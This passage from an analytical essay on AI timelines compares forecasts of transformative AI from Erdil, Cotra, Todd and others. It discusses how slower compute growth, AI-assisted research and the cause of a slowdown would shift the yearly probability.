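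Erdil also argued from revenue, estimating that remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past rate. But he expected the growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling. His example was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has had at most two real doublings since. So far, revenue at the leading AI companies has sped up instead. From $100 billion a year, it would reach $20 trillion in about five years if it tripled every year, and in about three years at the 2026 rate. Erdil can still reply that growth like this usually stops, but revenue over the past 18 months has not fit his default expectation of a slowdown.

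The table shows the yearly chances implied by these forecasts and by Cotra's from 2022. The forecasts concern different events, so the change along each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance at first | Yearly chance later | Compute growth in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 31–60% to the end of 2027 | – | slowing to about 1.25-fold by 2031 |
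| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Transformative AI | 15% to 2029 | 11% in 2030–2035 | about 1.5-fold |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 4.4% in 2030–2036, 6.4% in 2036–2040 | 2.2% in the 2040s | about 1.9-fold, using her 2020 trends |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI automates all remote work | 3.5% to 2035 | 3.3% in 2035–2045 | about 1.7-fold |

Todd, Cotra and Erdil expect fairly similar compute growth in the 2030s, but Todd's estimate of the yearly chance falls after 2029, Cotra's rises until 2040 and Erdil's hardly changes. They disagree mainly about how much more compute transformative AI needs. A slowdown lowers the yearly chance most for people who think that amount is probably small.

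All of these forecasts can change quickly. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier debate between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, Erdil's median for automating nearly all remote jobs was 40 years away, but it had fallen to 20 years by April 2025 and is now about 14. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Patel, who had expected the yearly chance to fall sharply after 2030, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

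Forecasts have also moved later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He saw a reasonable case that the same evidence should raise the chance of full automation by 2033, since time horizons were growing steadily and fast, but he didn't think this outweighed the lack of a sudden jump. Evidence like this can shift probability from one period to another while barely changing the median.

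### Slowdowns that people predicted too early

People have predicted a slowdown in AI several times, usually too early. CSET expected compute growth to slow soon after 2022, and many people thought in late 2024 that scaling had stopped working.

Construction has also been faster than expected. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, an example of how long very large projects take. Hyperion is now expected to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

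Forecasts of AI's abilities have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

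This record is a good reason to be unsure when the slowdown will come. In the two-route example, a forecaster who gives even odds that growth will have slowed by 2030, and thinks insight is unaffected, should put that year's chance at 4.5%, halfway between 5.9% and 3.1%. Averaging over many possible dates turns the sudden fall into a gradual decline. But money and chip production are still limited, despite past mistakes about timing, and each extra year of fast growth brings those limits closer.

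### Whether AI research can replace compute growth

Todd expects the yearly chance to fall only if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already contributes a good deal. If AI tripled the rate of insight and researchers didn't need more compute, the yearly chance from the insight route would be 6%, and the total in a slow year would be 7.1%, up from 5.9% before compute growth slowed.

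Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI is helping this much. Anthropic's researchers report that AI makes them 12 times as fast. He calculates that even if it made them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. He estimates that this corresponds to researchers being only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

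The OpenAI question compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Still, asking people about trade-offs is probably a better guide than asking how many times faster they feel. If AI made insight only 10% faster, and insight otherwise slowed in proportion to compute growth, the total chance in a year of slow compute growth would be 1.7% instead of 7.1%.

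Tadepalli also points out that METR measured how fast AI is getting better at AI research, not whether better AI research quickly leads to AI that beats experts at everything. Building such AI may require data from other kinds of work, which takes time to collect. If so, AI could be superhuman at research for years without transforming the economy. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's compute at most doubled.

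Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if there was nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He recommends planning for both outcomes. If AI takes over most AI research before compute growth slows, the years of fastest compute growth may not have the highest yearly chance of transformative AI.

### Why the reason for a slowdown matters

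The examples so far have assumed that compute growth slows for reasons external to AI. It could also slow because AI disappoints investors, and the slowdown would then be evidence about the technology.

In the example, after five years of fast compute growth there is a 40% probability that some amount of compute is enough for transformative AI. Suppose investors would lose confidence by 2030 in 20% of the cases where some amount is enough and in 60% of the cases where none is. If they lose confidence, the 40% should fall to 18%, and the scale route's yearly chance should fall from 1.1% to 0.5%. The slowdown lowers the yearly chance both because compute grows more slowly and because investors' loss of confidence is evidence that no amount of compute is enough.

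A shortage of lithography machines could mean the opposite, because companies are most likely to run into that limit if AI is so useful that they want more chips than factories can make. Reversing the same two percentages raises the 40% to 67% and the scale route's yearly chance to 1.7%. That is more than three times the chance after a loss of confidence, even though compute grows by the same 1.5-fold a year in both cases. Rising chip rental prices suggest that a shortage is currently the more likely cause of a slowdown.

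Governments or companies might also slow AI deliberately. Neither Todd nor Lifland and colleagues include this in their main forecasts. If the slowdown came because the newest models had become alarmingly capable, the threshold might be very close. The yearly chance would then stay low only while the restrictions held, and could jump as soon as they expired or somebody broke them.
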